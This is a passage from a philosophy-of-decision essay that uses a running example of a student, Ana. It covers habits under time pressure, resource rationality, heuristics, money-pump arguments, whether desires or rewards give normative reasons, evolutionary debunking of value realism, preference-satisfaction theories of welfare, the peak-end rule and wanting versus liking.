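Habits are easier to detect when people have to hurry. In *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had one group practise matching four images to four keys over 4,000 trials, and another group for only about 40. They then swapped the correct keys for two of the images. With little time to respond, the first group pressed the old keys more often than the second, but the difference disappeared when people had more than 0.6 seconds. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* likewise found that overtrained people favoured well-practised responses after about half a second to a second, but this bias had largely gone by three seconds.

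Swapping the keys doesn't change what any outcome is worth, though. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of just under 30 people for six days, then swapped responses for one group and devalued an outcome for the other. The first group gave old responses about 28 percentage points more often when they had the least time than when they had the most. In the second group, people who had to hurry did not respond more often for the devalued outcome, although they were slightly worse at telling it apart from the one that still had value. By the last day, this group's score on a test of which outcome went with which image had fallen from 93% to 79%, so some apparent habits may be lapses of memory.

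The evidence suggests that in simple laboratory tasks, people usually act for the sake of the outcome if they have a moment to think and remember what it is. But a few days of keyboard tasks provide little evidence about a routine that Ana has kept up for years.

### Biases as savings

If Ana goes to the café without thinking, she may be making a mistake, or she may be saving herself the trouble of deciding. According to *resource rationality*, an approach Lieder and Griffiths set out in 2020, many apparent biases come from making the best use of limited time and computing power. Researchers first specify the problem a person faces, then assume which mental operations are available and how much time and computing power each uses. They work out the best procedure under those limits, compare it with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two don't match.

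*Deciding How To Decide*, by Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, defines the net value of a way of deciding as the value of its outcome minus the cost of the resources it uses. The main cost is usually whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention.

Suppose Ana's habit is to see her friend on Thursdays, which is worth 5. On one Thursday in four she has fallen behind with her revision, and studying is worth 6.2. On the others, seeing her friend is best. She can find out which kind of Thursday it is only by going through her notes for 20 minutes. If she checks every week and then chooses the best option, she gets an average of

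0.25 × 6.2 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.3

so checking gains her 0.3. If her time is normally worth 1.5 an hour, 20 minutes costs her 0.5. Her best policy is to go out every Thursday without checking, even though on one Thursday in four she would have done better to study. An observer who ignored the cost of checking might conclude that she doesn't care much about the exam.

The theory also predicts when she will start checking. If passing becomes worth 14, studying is worth 11.6 on the Thursdays when she is behind, and checking gains her 1.65, so she should check. She should also check if her time is worth only 0.75 an hour, because 20 minutes would then be worth 0.25.

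*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains the overtrained rats' behaviour in a similar way. Working out the consequences of an action is accurate but slow. After long training, doing so seldom changes the decision, so the faster habit is the better choice until something unexpected happens to the food.

Glimcher, in *Efficiently irrational*, applies the idea to the brain itself. Neurons need energy to represent values precisely, and at some point more precision costs more than it gains. He proposes that the brain economises by representing each option's value relative to the others on offer, a mechanism known as *divisive normalisation*. In a simple version, the response to option i is

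Rᵢ = vᵢ / (σ + v₁ + v₂ + …)

where the v's are the values of the options and σ is a constant. If σ is 1 and Ana can choose between her friend at 5 and resting at 4, the responses are 0.5 and 0.4. If a concert worth 10 is also available, they fall to 0.25 and 0.2. The gap between them has halved, so the same amount of random noise will make her confuse their order more often. Studies by Glimcher and colleagues found this effect of a third option, but in 2020 Sebastian Gluth and colleagues failed to replicate it, and the two groups disagree about how to analyse the data.

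Glimcher's main example is Nick Leeson, a trader whose secret bets bankrupted Barings Bank in 1995. As his losses grew, Leeson accepted risks he had previously turned down. Glimcher attributes this to the widening gap between Leeson's balance and the level he was trying to get back to. That may well explain the trades, but it would explain them just as well if the brain's use of reference points were wasteful. The claim about efficiency is instead meant to explain why brains judge outcomes against a reference point at all. To support it, we would need to know how much energy a more precise brain would use and how much better its choices would be.

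### Can costs explain anything?

Critics object that a modeller can make any behaviour look optimal by adding the right cost. If Ana goes out without checking her notes, the modeller can say that checking costs more than 0.3, and if she checks, that it costs less. This is the triviality problem again, with the modeller adjusting a cost instead of a reward. Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that the mental effort a decision takes is hard to measure.

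The objection is correct when modellers infer the cost from the choice they want to explain. But researchers can measure costs separately, for example by finding how much they must pay people to do a demanding task instead of an easy one. They can also change the cost and see how people's behaviour changes. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues did this in 2018 with *anchoring*, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the first number they consider. If people stop adjusting when further thought isn't worth the time, they should adjust less when the cost of time is higher, and more when the cost of errors is higher. Two experiments confirmed both predictions, which a fixed bias would not have produced.

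These results show that people trade accuracy against time, but not that they do so optimally. Deciding whether to think also takes thought, so the optimising has to stop at some point to avoid an infinite regress. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain uses two rough guides, the average reward it has been getting and how much careful choices improve outcomes. This is plausible, but it means that people use rules of thumb to decide how to decide.

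### Rules that maximise nothing

Other psychologists think people don't maximise anything, and instead rely on heuristics that work well in familiar surroundings. Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known defender of this view, uses an example that resembles Friedman's billiard player. A fielder who catches a high ball behaves as if he had calculated where it would land, but he can also catch it by watching the ball and adjusting his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. A fielder who had calculated the landing point could run straight there and wait, whereas one who follows the rule arrives at the same time as the ball and can't say beforehand where it will come down. Studies of how fielders run fit this kind of rule better, so the "as if" model predicts that the fielder will catch the ball but not how he will run to it.

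Simple rules can also do better than attempts to find the optimum. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 sophisticated investment methods with dividing money equally among the available assets. None of the 14 was consistently better, because they had to estimate so much from limited data. An investor who splits money equally may therefore do as well as anyone could with the same information, without maximising anything.

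Defenders of heuristics have to explain why someone uses one rule rather than another. If they pick the rule after seeing the behaviour, they have as much freedom to fit it as modellers who add costs. They also have to explain why people put in more effort when mistakes carry larger penalties, as in the anchoring experiments. Sripada's position seems the most plausible, that people often choose by simple rules but value helps explain which ones they use. This is compatible with a reward model at the computational level, but it gives no reason to expect that people choose the best possible rule.

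### How the options get on the list

Someone's choice also depends on which options they consider, whereas costs and heuristics affect only how they choose among those options. In Ana's table, she chooses between resting, seeing her friend and studying, but she might instead ask herself whether to stay in or go out. Suppose that when she stays in, she usually rests three times out of four and studies once, and that she judges staying in by this average. At γ = 0.9, staying in then seems worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 6.2 = 4.55, so she goes out. If she had considered the three options separately, she would have studied. Her rewards and discount factor are the same in both cases, but an observer who assumed that she had considered all three options might conclude that she was impatient.

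Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that such divisions are part of what a person values. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now a convinced atheist. When Masha plans a meal, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and this may lead to a different dinner than "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz's argument runs as follows:

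1. The way people divide up possibilities affects what they choose, and contains information about values that we couldn't work out from their current rewards.
2. These divisions have intelligible causes of their own, such as a person's past, culture or language.
3. If the divisions merely reflected current rewards, we could derive them from those rewards, as an engineer can when designing a robot to get through a maze.
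4. The best explanation is therefore that the divisions are themselves part of valuing.

Aronowitz supports the second step with a study in which French and German speakers watched videos and marked where a new event began. French speakers, whose language tends to use a new verb when someone changes direction, were more likely to mark a new event there. Goals shape divisions too, as Amir, Niv and Langdon argue in *States as goal-directed concepts* (2024). Aronowitz can accept this, since she denies only that current goals account for all our divisions.

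The first two steps are convincing as a criticism of modellers who take the list of options for granted. The last step is weaker, because something can influence choices without being a value. It would be odd to say that French speakers care more about changes of direction. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to protect birds but chooses windows by whether they are single- or double-glazed, although he knows a visible coating matters more. She calls him ambivalent about birds, but it seems at least as natural to say that he cares about them and didn't think of the coating.

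Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for traces of people's former values in how they divide up possibilities. One could start by asking someone like Masha to plan her dinner with a different question, such as "spicy or mild?" If she happily ended up with a cheeseburger, "meat or dairy?" was probably just a habit of thought. If she was reluctant, or kept returning to the old question, that would be more reason to think she still cares about the rule.

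## Does maximising a reward justify a choice?

A modeller might one day fully explain how Ana came to study, including which options she considered, what each was worth to her, and how she chose between them. Ana could understand the explanation and still wonder whether she ought to have gone out with her friend.

Philosophers distinguish *explanatory reasons*, which account for why someone acted, from *normative reasons*, which count in favour of an action. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, imagines someone who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it is vodka. Her belief explains why she drinks it, and given that belief she isn't irrational, but nothing about the vinegar counts in favour of drinking it. Ana would be in the same position if she spent the evening studying for an exam the university had cancelled.

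It is tempting to get from one kind of reason to the other in a single step:

1. Studying has a higher total reward for Ana than anything else she can do.
2. Therefore, Ana ought to study.

The first statement describes Ana and the second recommends something to her. In the eighteenth century, David Hume remarked on how easily writers slide from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, and philosophers now call the difference between them the *is-ought gap*. To get from the first statement to the second, we need a further premise, that Ana ought to do whatever maximises her reward function. Defenders of this premise usually argue either that she would be inconsistent if she did anything else, or that her desires give her reasons to act.

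### Paying for what you could have had for nothing

The best-known argument from consistency, the *money pump*, is meant to show that rational preferences are transitive. Suppose Ana follows the majority of her bodily, social and long-term systems, so she prefers resting to seeing her friend, seeing her friend to studying, and studying to resting. She is going to rest this evening, but her flatmate can arrange any of the three for her. He offers to let her study instead, and she accepts. He then offers her the evening with her friend, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers to let her rest for one euro. If she prefers resting to seeing her friend by more than a euro's worth, she pays. She now has the evening she started with and one euro less, and he can repeat the same offers.

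If Ana knows about all three offers in advance, she can protect herself. She can foresee that if she accepts the second offer, the evening with her friend, she will then pay to swap it for resting and end up a euro poorer. She would rather study, so she stops after the first swap. Gustafsson (2022) accepts this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments* and replies with a different sequence, in which the flatmate asks for the money first and any offer that Ana accepts is final.

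| Offer | If Ana accepts | If she refuses | What she does, or would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She rests and pays 1 euro | He makes offer 2 | Accepts, because refusing would lead to an evening with her friend |
| 2 | She sees her friend | He makes offer 3 | Accepts, because refusing would lead to studying |
| 3 | She studies | She rests and pays nothing | Accepts, because she prefers studying to resting |

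This time Ana pays a euro to rest because she plans ahead, working backwards from the last offer. She could have rested for nothing by refusing all three offers.

Ana could still avoid the loss by being resolute, which means deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson assumes she should consider only the options still open to her, whatever she planned earlier, and people who value keeping to a plan may reject that assumption. But a resolute Ana would have to turn down studying at the third offer even though she prefers it to resting. Resoluteness is therefore a poor defence of having all three preferences, because Ana avoids the loss by not acting on one of them.

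Ana might also say that resting after paying needlessly is a different outcome from resting after paying, and that she likes it less. If she dislikes it enough, she will refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that if people could redescribe outcomes without limit, no series of choices would count as inconsistent. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. Some rule of this kind seems necessary, but then we have to decide which differences are reasonable to care about before we can test anyone for consistency. Sen's dinner guest counts as consistent only if it is reasonable to care whether an apple is the largest on the plate.

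The argument also covers less than people often suppose. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) notes that philosophers dispute both steps of the argument, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality. He adds that even if both steps are sound, the argument rules out only cycles of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, violates transitivity without having such a cycle. Gustafsson has since tried to extend the argument to these cases and to most of the other axioms of expected utility, though he grants that for continuity he has only something close to a money pump.

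### What consistency leaves open

Even if the money pump shows that Ana must give up one of her three preferences, it doesn't show which, because giving up any one of them would make her consistent. If she stops preferring studying to resting, her best option is to rest. If she stops preferring resting to her friend's company, her best option is to go out. If she stops preferring his company to studying, her best option is to study.

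Ana may need advice even more if her preferences contain no cycle. If a night at the slot machines brings her a reward of 9, she can rank it above studying at 6.2, her friend at 5 and resting at 4. Nobody can pump money out of her by exploiting that ranking, but she may well lose money gambling. Korsgaard similarly argues that the *instrumental principle*, the rule that we should take the means to our ends, doesn't tell us what our ends should be.

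*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* goes further and argues that nobody is required to take the means to an end unless there are some ends that everyone is required to have. Wallace (2001) disagrees in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, arguing that the instrumental principle applies to people even when they don't regard their end as good. This seems right about ordinary criticism. If Ana is determined to gamble and gets on the wrong bus to the casino, she has made a mistake by her own standards, whether or not she should be going. But this supports only a conclusion about what she must do if she keeps that end, and she might do better to give it up.

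A defender of maximising could reply that a maximum is only the fullest realisation of the ends Ana already has, not a further end. Korsgaard compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that, because each person desires their own happiness, everyone's total happiness is desirable. But the largest total may require sacrificing one person's happiness, and that person can ask why they should accept the sacrifice. Similarly, the patient Ana gets a higher total by studying but misses her evening with her friend. If simply wanting to see him gave her a reason to do so, we still need an argument that a larger total outweighs that reason. Korsgaard concludes that recommending the maximum means adopting a particular view of what is good.

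### Do desires give reasons?

Hume held that reason discovers what is true or false. Desires and actions are neither, so in his view they can't be contrary to reason. In *Against All Reason?* (2009), Finlay takes this to mean that Hume recognised no rational requirements at all, not even the instrumental principle. But many of Hume's followers claim that people's desires give them normative reasons. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder gives the example of Ronnie and Bradley, who are both invited to a party with dancing. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the difference seems to come from what they like.

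If this is right, Ana's fondness for her friend gives her some reason to see him, but this falls far short of establishing the missing premise. Schroeder himself denies that a stronger desire always gives a weightier reason, so an option's total reward might not measure how strong the reasons for it are.

The rewards that a modeller infers may not measure desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could make these choices consistent by adding a reward for the satisfaction of getting a bargain. But if we do this for every impulse, bias and habit, utility becomes whatever part of a preference belief doesn't explain, and it is no longer clear why anyone ought to maximise it.

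Derek Parfit argued that some reasons don't depend on desires. In *On What Matters* (2011), he imagines someone who knows that an event will put him in agony but, even after thinking clearly about it, has no desire to avoid the agony. If all reasons came from his present desires, he would have no reason to avoid it unless it interfered with something else he wanted. Parfit thought this was plainly false, because the nature of agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it.

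His earlier book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to those on any future Tuesday. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, and that he will mind the pain as much as anyone would when the day comes.

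A reward function can represent this man. Suppose the pain of the Tuesday operation is −100 and that of the Wednesday operation is −10, but he gives future Tuesdays a weight of 0 and other days a weight of 1. The operations are then worth 0 and −10 to him, so choosing Tuesday maximises his reward. If this seems irrational, the problem must be his weights. We should then also ask whether Ana is justified in giving a reward half its weight because it comes one period later. Her discount factor is easy to defend if it represents the chance that she won't be around to collect the reward, but if it represents only the delay, it may not be much better than indifference to Tuesdays.

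Someone who thinks that all reasons come from desires could point out that on Tuesday the man will badly want the pain to stop, and say that this future desire already gives him a reason to avoid it. But he doesn't now care about what he will want on Tuesday, so the rule that he should take it into account can't come from his present desires. Schroeder answers instead that some reasons are so general that almost any desire would support them. On this view, agony would stop the man from doing nearly everything he wants to do, so his other desires give him a reason to avoid it. This gets the right result for an odd reason, since agony seems bad because of how it feels, rather than because it stops him from doing other things.

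The agony case is persuasive against the view that all reasons come from present desires. It is much less persuasive about evenings out, because nobody thinks Bradley is making a mistake by not wanting to dance. Wolf, in *Where the Reasons Come From*, nevertheless argues that values are more basic than goals even in everyday cases. If heavy traffic gives you a reason to leave early for the airport, you could explain this by saying that you would otherwise miss your flight or that it would be good to catch it. Both explanations give the same reason, but Wolf thinks the one that appeals to value is deeper. On this view, the 8 for passing Ana's exam supports studying only if passing is worth something.

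### A rule that nobody can break

Even a defender of desire-based reasons can't read the missing premise as a prediction of what people would do. Korsgaard argues, following Immanuel Kant, that a principle can guide someone only if they can violate it. Suppose "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" meant only that you would go if you understood how it would affect your happiness. The statement would then be a prediction, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If she isn't home, the prediction was wrong, but she hasn't failed to follow any advice. Korsgaard adds that if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, it wouldn't follow that reason required them to.

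This condition rules out the triviality problem's reward function, which rewards Ana for whatever she does. Telling her to maximise it is telling her to do whatever she is going to do. But she can fail to maximise a reward function that she accepts beforehand. If she accepts the numbers in the original table, with γ at 0.9, and still goes out, she falls short by 1.2.

Softmax models fall between these two cases. On the evenings when the patient Ana doesn't study, she may be maximising in circumstances that the modeller can't see, or she may be falling short of her own standard by mistake. The modeller can't tell which from her behaviour.

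Korsgaard doesn't require that people often violate a principle for it to be normative. The rules of English grammar describe how English speakers build sentences and also set the standard for doing it correctly, and a principle of reason could be descriptive and normative in the same way. But she thinks violations do occur. An addict may understand why he shouldn't take heroin, take it anyway, and then tell himself that just this once it will do him no harm. Someone who believes that people always pursue what they take to be best would have to say that he first made an error of judgement and then acted on it, but Korsgaard thinks this reverses the order of events.

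Finlay accepts the condition but uses it to argue against the instrumental principle. He first shows how hard the principle is to state. If a man has set his heart on giving his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it, he surely isn't rationally required to steal. So the principle must require people either to take the necessary means *or* to give up the end. An idle wish doesn't require anyone to do either, so having an end must involve being committed to it. Finlay argues that once this is spelled out, nobody can violate the principle, so it isn't a norm. If Ana says she is set on passing but watches television all evening, he can question whether she was committed to passing at the time. This reply is plausible for some lapses, but it seems forced for the addict.

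The condition is also disputed. Fix's *The Error Condition* discusses an objection from the philosopher Douglas Lavin that it would exempt a perfectly rational being, who never errs, from the principles of reason. Lavin therefore prefers a weaker condition, which requires only that some kind of action would violate the principle, even if the agent in question could never perform it. The trivial reward function fails this condition too, because anyone who acted differently would be assigned a different function, so no action by anyone could count as a violation.

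### From axioms to advice

Meacham and Weisberg object that the theorems about utility prove too little to supply the missing premise. The theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms fits the description of an expected utility maximiser. The argument from these theorems adds that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and concludes that we ought to maximise expected utility. But someone can fit that description without actually maximising expected utility, just as we can describe a bank machine as a human clerk who never gets tired even though it isn't one.

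They give the example of Jones, who has a glass of single malt whisky. Drinking it has the highest expected utility given what he really believes and values, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still be consistent, since they could be those of a puritan who maximises expected utility. Jones can therefore satisfy the axioms while acting against his own values.

One could close the gap by assuming that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are the person's real ones, an assumption philosophers call *Representation Accuracy*. Meacham and Weisberg argue that if this is a factual claim about people who satisfy the axioms, there is no evidence for it, because real people regularly violate the axioms. If it is true by definition, they argue, then everyone who has utilities in this sense already maximises them, and telling people to do so gives them no guidance.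 This second objection leads back to Korsgaard's condition.

Defenders of the theorems have tried to do without the assumption, mainly in order to show that our degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. David Christensen adds a norm instead: if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer winning a prize if B happens to winning the same prize if A happens. Meacham and Weisberg point out that many other scales would satisfy this norm equally well. For example, one could replace every probability p below 1 with

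f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2

and give certainty a value of infinity. If Ana gives herself a 0.8 chance of passing and thinks there is a 0.5 chance of rain, the new numbers are 3 and 0. They put the two events in the same order, so they support the same preferences between prizes, but they aren't probabilities.

Lyle Zynda accepts this and concludes that only the order is real. On his view, we could no longer say that Ana is *much* more confident of one thing than another, or multiply her reward for passing by her chance of getting it.

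A more modest defence is that people ought to choose *as if* they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this only repeats the starting assumption that people's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, so the theorem adds nothing. They suggest defending expected utility maximisation as we would a claim in ethics, by weighing arguments for and against it and testing it on particular cases. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) starts with probabilities and utilities instead of deriving them from preferences. He bases his norms on *dominance*, the idea that you should prefer an option that is better however things turn out. This avoids the gap between having a utility and making choices that merely fit one. But it takes Ana's utilities as given, so it can't show that she should give passing an exam an 8 or that she shouldn't give the slot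 machines a 9.

### If evolution chose the rewards

How something came to be rewarding may matter when we ask whether it deserves its reward. Ana probably enjoys food and company partly because her ancestors left more descendants if they ate well and kept their friends. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks what this implies for *realism* about value, the view that some things are good, or worth doing, independently of anyone's attitudes.

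Street begins with judgements that people make in very different cultures. Most people think that if an action helps them survive, that counts in its favour, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures who believed the opposite would have run off cliffs and attacked their young. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have helped them. Street thinks that selection acted on simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than on fully formed judgements, and that language and reflection later built on those tendencies. She stresses that her argument depends on evolutionary claims that are partly speculative.

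Realists then face a dilemma about how selection relates to the truth about value. If the two are unrelated, evolution could have pushed us towards the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of our value judgements are probably wrong. If realists say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value, their explanation competes with a simpler scientific one, which is that caring for one's children leads to more surviving children whether or not it is good.

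*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the second option, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. Other realists reply that our beliefs about value could match the truth without anyone perceiving it. If survival is usually good, then selection has led us to a true belief by making us value survival. This makes the match less mysterious, but only for those who already accept that survival is good, which is the kind of judgement in question. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), another common response is that the same argument would undermine realism about reasons for *belief*, and that it would be crazy to think that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that a more recent form of realism, associated with T. M. Scanlon, avoids Street's version of the dilemma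 but faces another.

Street is arguing against a theory about what makes friendship valuable, and her argument doesn't imply that Ana should stop caring about her friend. If Ana's reasons ultimately depend on her own attitudes, as Street believes, then evolution's role in forming those attitudes doesn't undermine her reasons. But on this view, Parfit's man would have no reason to avoid the worse operation if his indifference to future Tuesdays survived full reflection. In a later paper Street accepted this and argued that such a person, imagined in enough detail, would seem alien to us rather than irrational. The appeal of her way out of the dilemma depends largely on whether one can believe that such a person would have no reason to avoid agony.

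### Reward as evidence of what we value

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell suggested that reward signals have a more limited role, as evidence of what a person values, much as they do in evidentialism about reward. They start from the way people talk about their own values. Someone might say that she thought she wanted a certain career but found it disappointing, or that she had only been following what others expected of her. These remarks sound like corrections of a belief, and if people can learn what they value, something must serve as evidence.

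They give the example of escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that she values it. She then hears that it is ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values it. When she learns that it is healthy, she raises the estimate again without feeling anything, because she already values health. Finally, she reflects that people have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouths, so she discounts her disgust as weak evidence of what she values.

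The last step is a standard form of reasoning called *explaining away*. Suppose Ana starts with a 0.3 probability that eating the dish goes against her values and an independent 0.5 probability that she has an inborn aversion to insects. She will feel disgust if and only if at least one of these is true, so the chance of disgust is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If she feels it, the probability that eating the dish goes against her values rises to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. If she then learns that she has the aversion, the probability falls back to 0.3, because the aversion would have caused disgust whether or not eating the dish went against her values.

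Wentworth and Lorell present this as a way to bridge the is-ought gap, but it does so only partly. Ana could learn from her reward signals that she values something, but that is still a fact about her. To conclude that she ought to pursue it, she has to assume that her values give her reasons, and Parfit's cases apply to values as much as to desires. The proposal is more useful as an objection to the original inference, because if rewards are only evidence of what she values, an action can maximise her reward signals and still be a mistake by her own standards.

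One reader of the proposal objected that talk of learning *about* our values implies there is a fact for our beliefs to approach, whereas people's desires may keep shifting as they think and never converge. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell accept that values don't correspond to any physical thing. They compare values to a fictional character, whom we can have beliefs about even though we only see him on a page or screen. Our reward signals correspond to the screen. But explaining away treats our values as a possible cause of those signals, and it is hard to see how something fictional could cause disgust.

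Another reader described a sadist who feels good when he hurts people but doesn't want to be someone who hurts them. Wentworth and Lorell can say that the sadist explains the pleasure away as an inborn response. But hunger and affection are inborn too, and that doesn't lead Ana to discount the pleasure of a meal with her friend. To know which rewards to discount, she seems to need some idea of her values that doesn't come from the rewards.

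If people could choose their own rewards, they would presumably use their values to decide what should feel good, so the rewards could not be the basis for those values. Ana already does this on a small scale when she promises herself cake after an evening of revision. She arranges the treat because she thinks studying is worthwhile, so enjoying the cake is not evidence for that view.

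## Is what people choose a good measure of what is good for them?

Even if Ana's choices can't show what she ought to do, they might show what is good for her. Many economists assume they do. For example, when cost-benefit analysts assess a new road, they ask how much people would pay for it and use that amount to measure its benefit.

One way to defend this practice is with a *preference-satisfaction theory of welfare*, on which being well off consists in getting what you prefer. Rival theories identify welfare with pleasure or some other state of mind, or with a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit you whether or not you want them. As Fumagalli explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025), a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, so satisfaction here isn't a feeling. On this view, if Ana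 wanted to pass her exam and has passed, she is already better off, even if she hasn't received her result yet.

Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, makes a weaker claim. He thinks people's preferences are sometimes good evidence of what will benefit them, and that when they aren't, there is little reason to satisfy them. On his view, a preference is like a thermometer reading, which is useful because it usually follows the patient's temperature, though changing the reading would not treat a fever.

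### False beliefs, sacrifice, addiction and deprivation

Hausman and McPherson argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009) that preferences are reliable indicators of welfare if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will do so. But people can have other aims, and they can misjudge what will benefit them.

Suppose Ana spends the evening studying for an exam, unaware that the university has cancelled it. She got the evening she preferred, but it did her no good. A preference-satisfaction theorist can answer that her real preference was to pass, and that it remains unsatisfied. Most such theorists go further and count only *informed* preferences, the ones she would form with accurate information about her options.

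Requiring that preferences be informed doesn't solve the problem of self-sacrifice. If Ana sits up with a sick friend, knowing that she will have a miserable night, she has an informed preference for doing so. An informed-preference theory then implies that the miserable night is better for her than the alternatives, and that nobody can knowingly sacrifice their own welfare. To avoid this, theorists can count only preferences about the person's own life, but it is hard to say which those are. Parfit imagined that you meet a stranger who is ill, hope that she recovers, and never hear of her again. If she recovers years later, it seems odd to say that your life has gone better. Hausman's simpler answer is that Ana wasn't trying to benefit herself, so her choice is no evidence about her welfare.

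An addicted smoker may know all the risks and still light another cigarette. If he would rather not have the craving, a preference-satisfaction theorist can say that this preference matters more than the one he acts on, but then needs to explain why. Hausman lists addiction, along with inattention and overconfidence, among the flaws that make preferences poor evidence of what is good for people.

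The hardest case for both views is a preference that has adapted to deprivation. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who have never had much often stop wanting more. A woman whose family kept her out of school may sincerely prefer a life without education and have no false beliefs about what schools teach. If her welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, she has lost nothing. Hausman can say that she is a poor judge of her own good, but only by relying on some other idea of what is good for her. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Sarch (2015) argues more generally that defenders of the evidential view still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough as evidence of welfare.

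### Pain in the moment and pain in memory

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tried to supply such a measure. He distinguished *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad the outcome feels from moment to moment. Bentham used "utility" to mean something like experienced utility, but most economists now use it to mean decision utility.

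Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, describes an early experiment in which what people chose was not what was better for them. Participants held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. When asked which experience to repeat, a clear majority chose the longer one.

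Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose the pain is 8 in each of the two half-minutes that both trials share, and 5 in the long trial's extra half-minute. The short trial contains 16 units of pain and the long one 21. But the average of the worst and final moments is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one, so people remember the long one as less bad.

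Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the idea in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) on 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but less painful than the earlier part of the procedure.

| | Standard procedure | Extended procedure |
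|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0 to 10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Total discomfort as remembered (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory is clear but modest. The effect on behaviour is less certain than Armitage suggests. He reports that significantly more patients returned, but chance could easily produce the difference between return rates of 48% and 53%. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for three factors, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group (margin of error 2% to 96%). The adjustment is reasonable because, by chance, fewer patients in that group had had a colonoscopy before (41% against 47%), and patients who have had one are more likely to return. But the researchers chose the three factors after seeing which ones predicted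 returning.

The trial also doesn't show that patients preferred more pain, because average pain multiplied by duration is slightly lower in the extended group and no patient chose between the two procedures. The cold-water experiment is better evidence that people will choose an experience with more total pain.

A preference-satisfaction theorist could reply that the participants would have chosen the short trial if someone had shown them a minute-by-minute record. Some might not have, though, because a memory lasts much longer than 30 seconds of cold water. The moment-by-moment total isn't obviously the right measure of welfare either. A patient who remembers a colonoscopy less badly may come back for the next one, where the doctor may find a cancer early. Armitage accepts this benefit but argues that doctors who prolong pain without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy.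 Telling the patient might stop the longer procedure from improving the memory.

### Wanting without liking

In the cold-water experiment, people misjudged an experience after it was over. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that animals can also pursue something more eagerly without enjoying it more, or enjoy it without pursuing it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape at something bitter, much as human babies do, so researchers use these reactions to measure how much a rat likes a taste. In 1989 Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before. In a later experiment, mice bred to have about 70% more dopamine between their neurons ran more eagerly to a sweet reward than normal mice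 did, but showed no more signs of liking it.

Berridge and Terry Robinson used the distinction to explain addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more and more sensitive to anything associated with the drug, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. Someone who inferred a reward function from an addict's choices would assign the drug a very high reward, although the addict may enjoy it less than he used to and may not think it worth taking.

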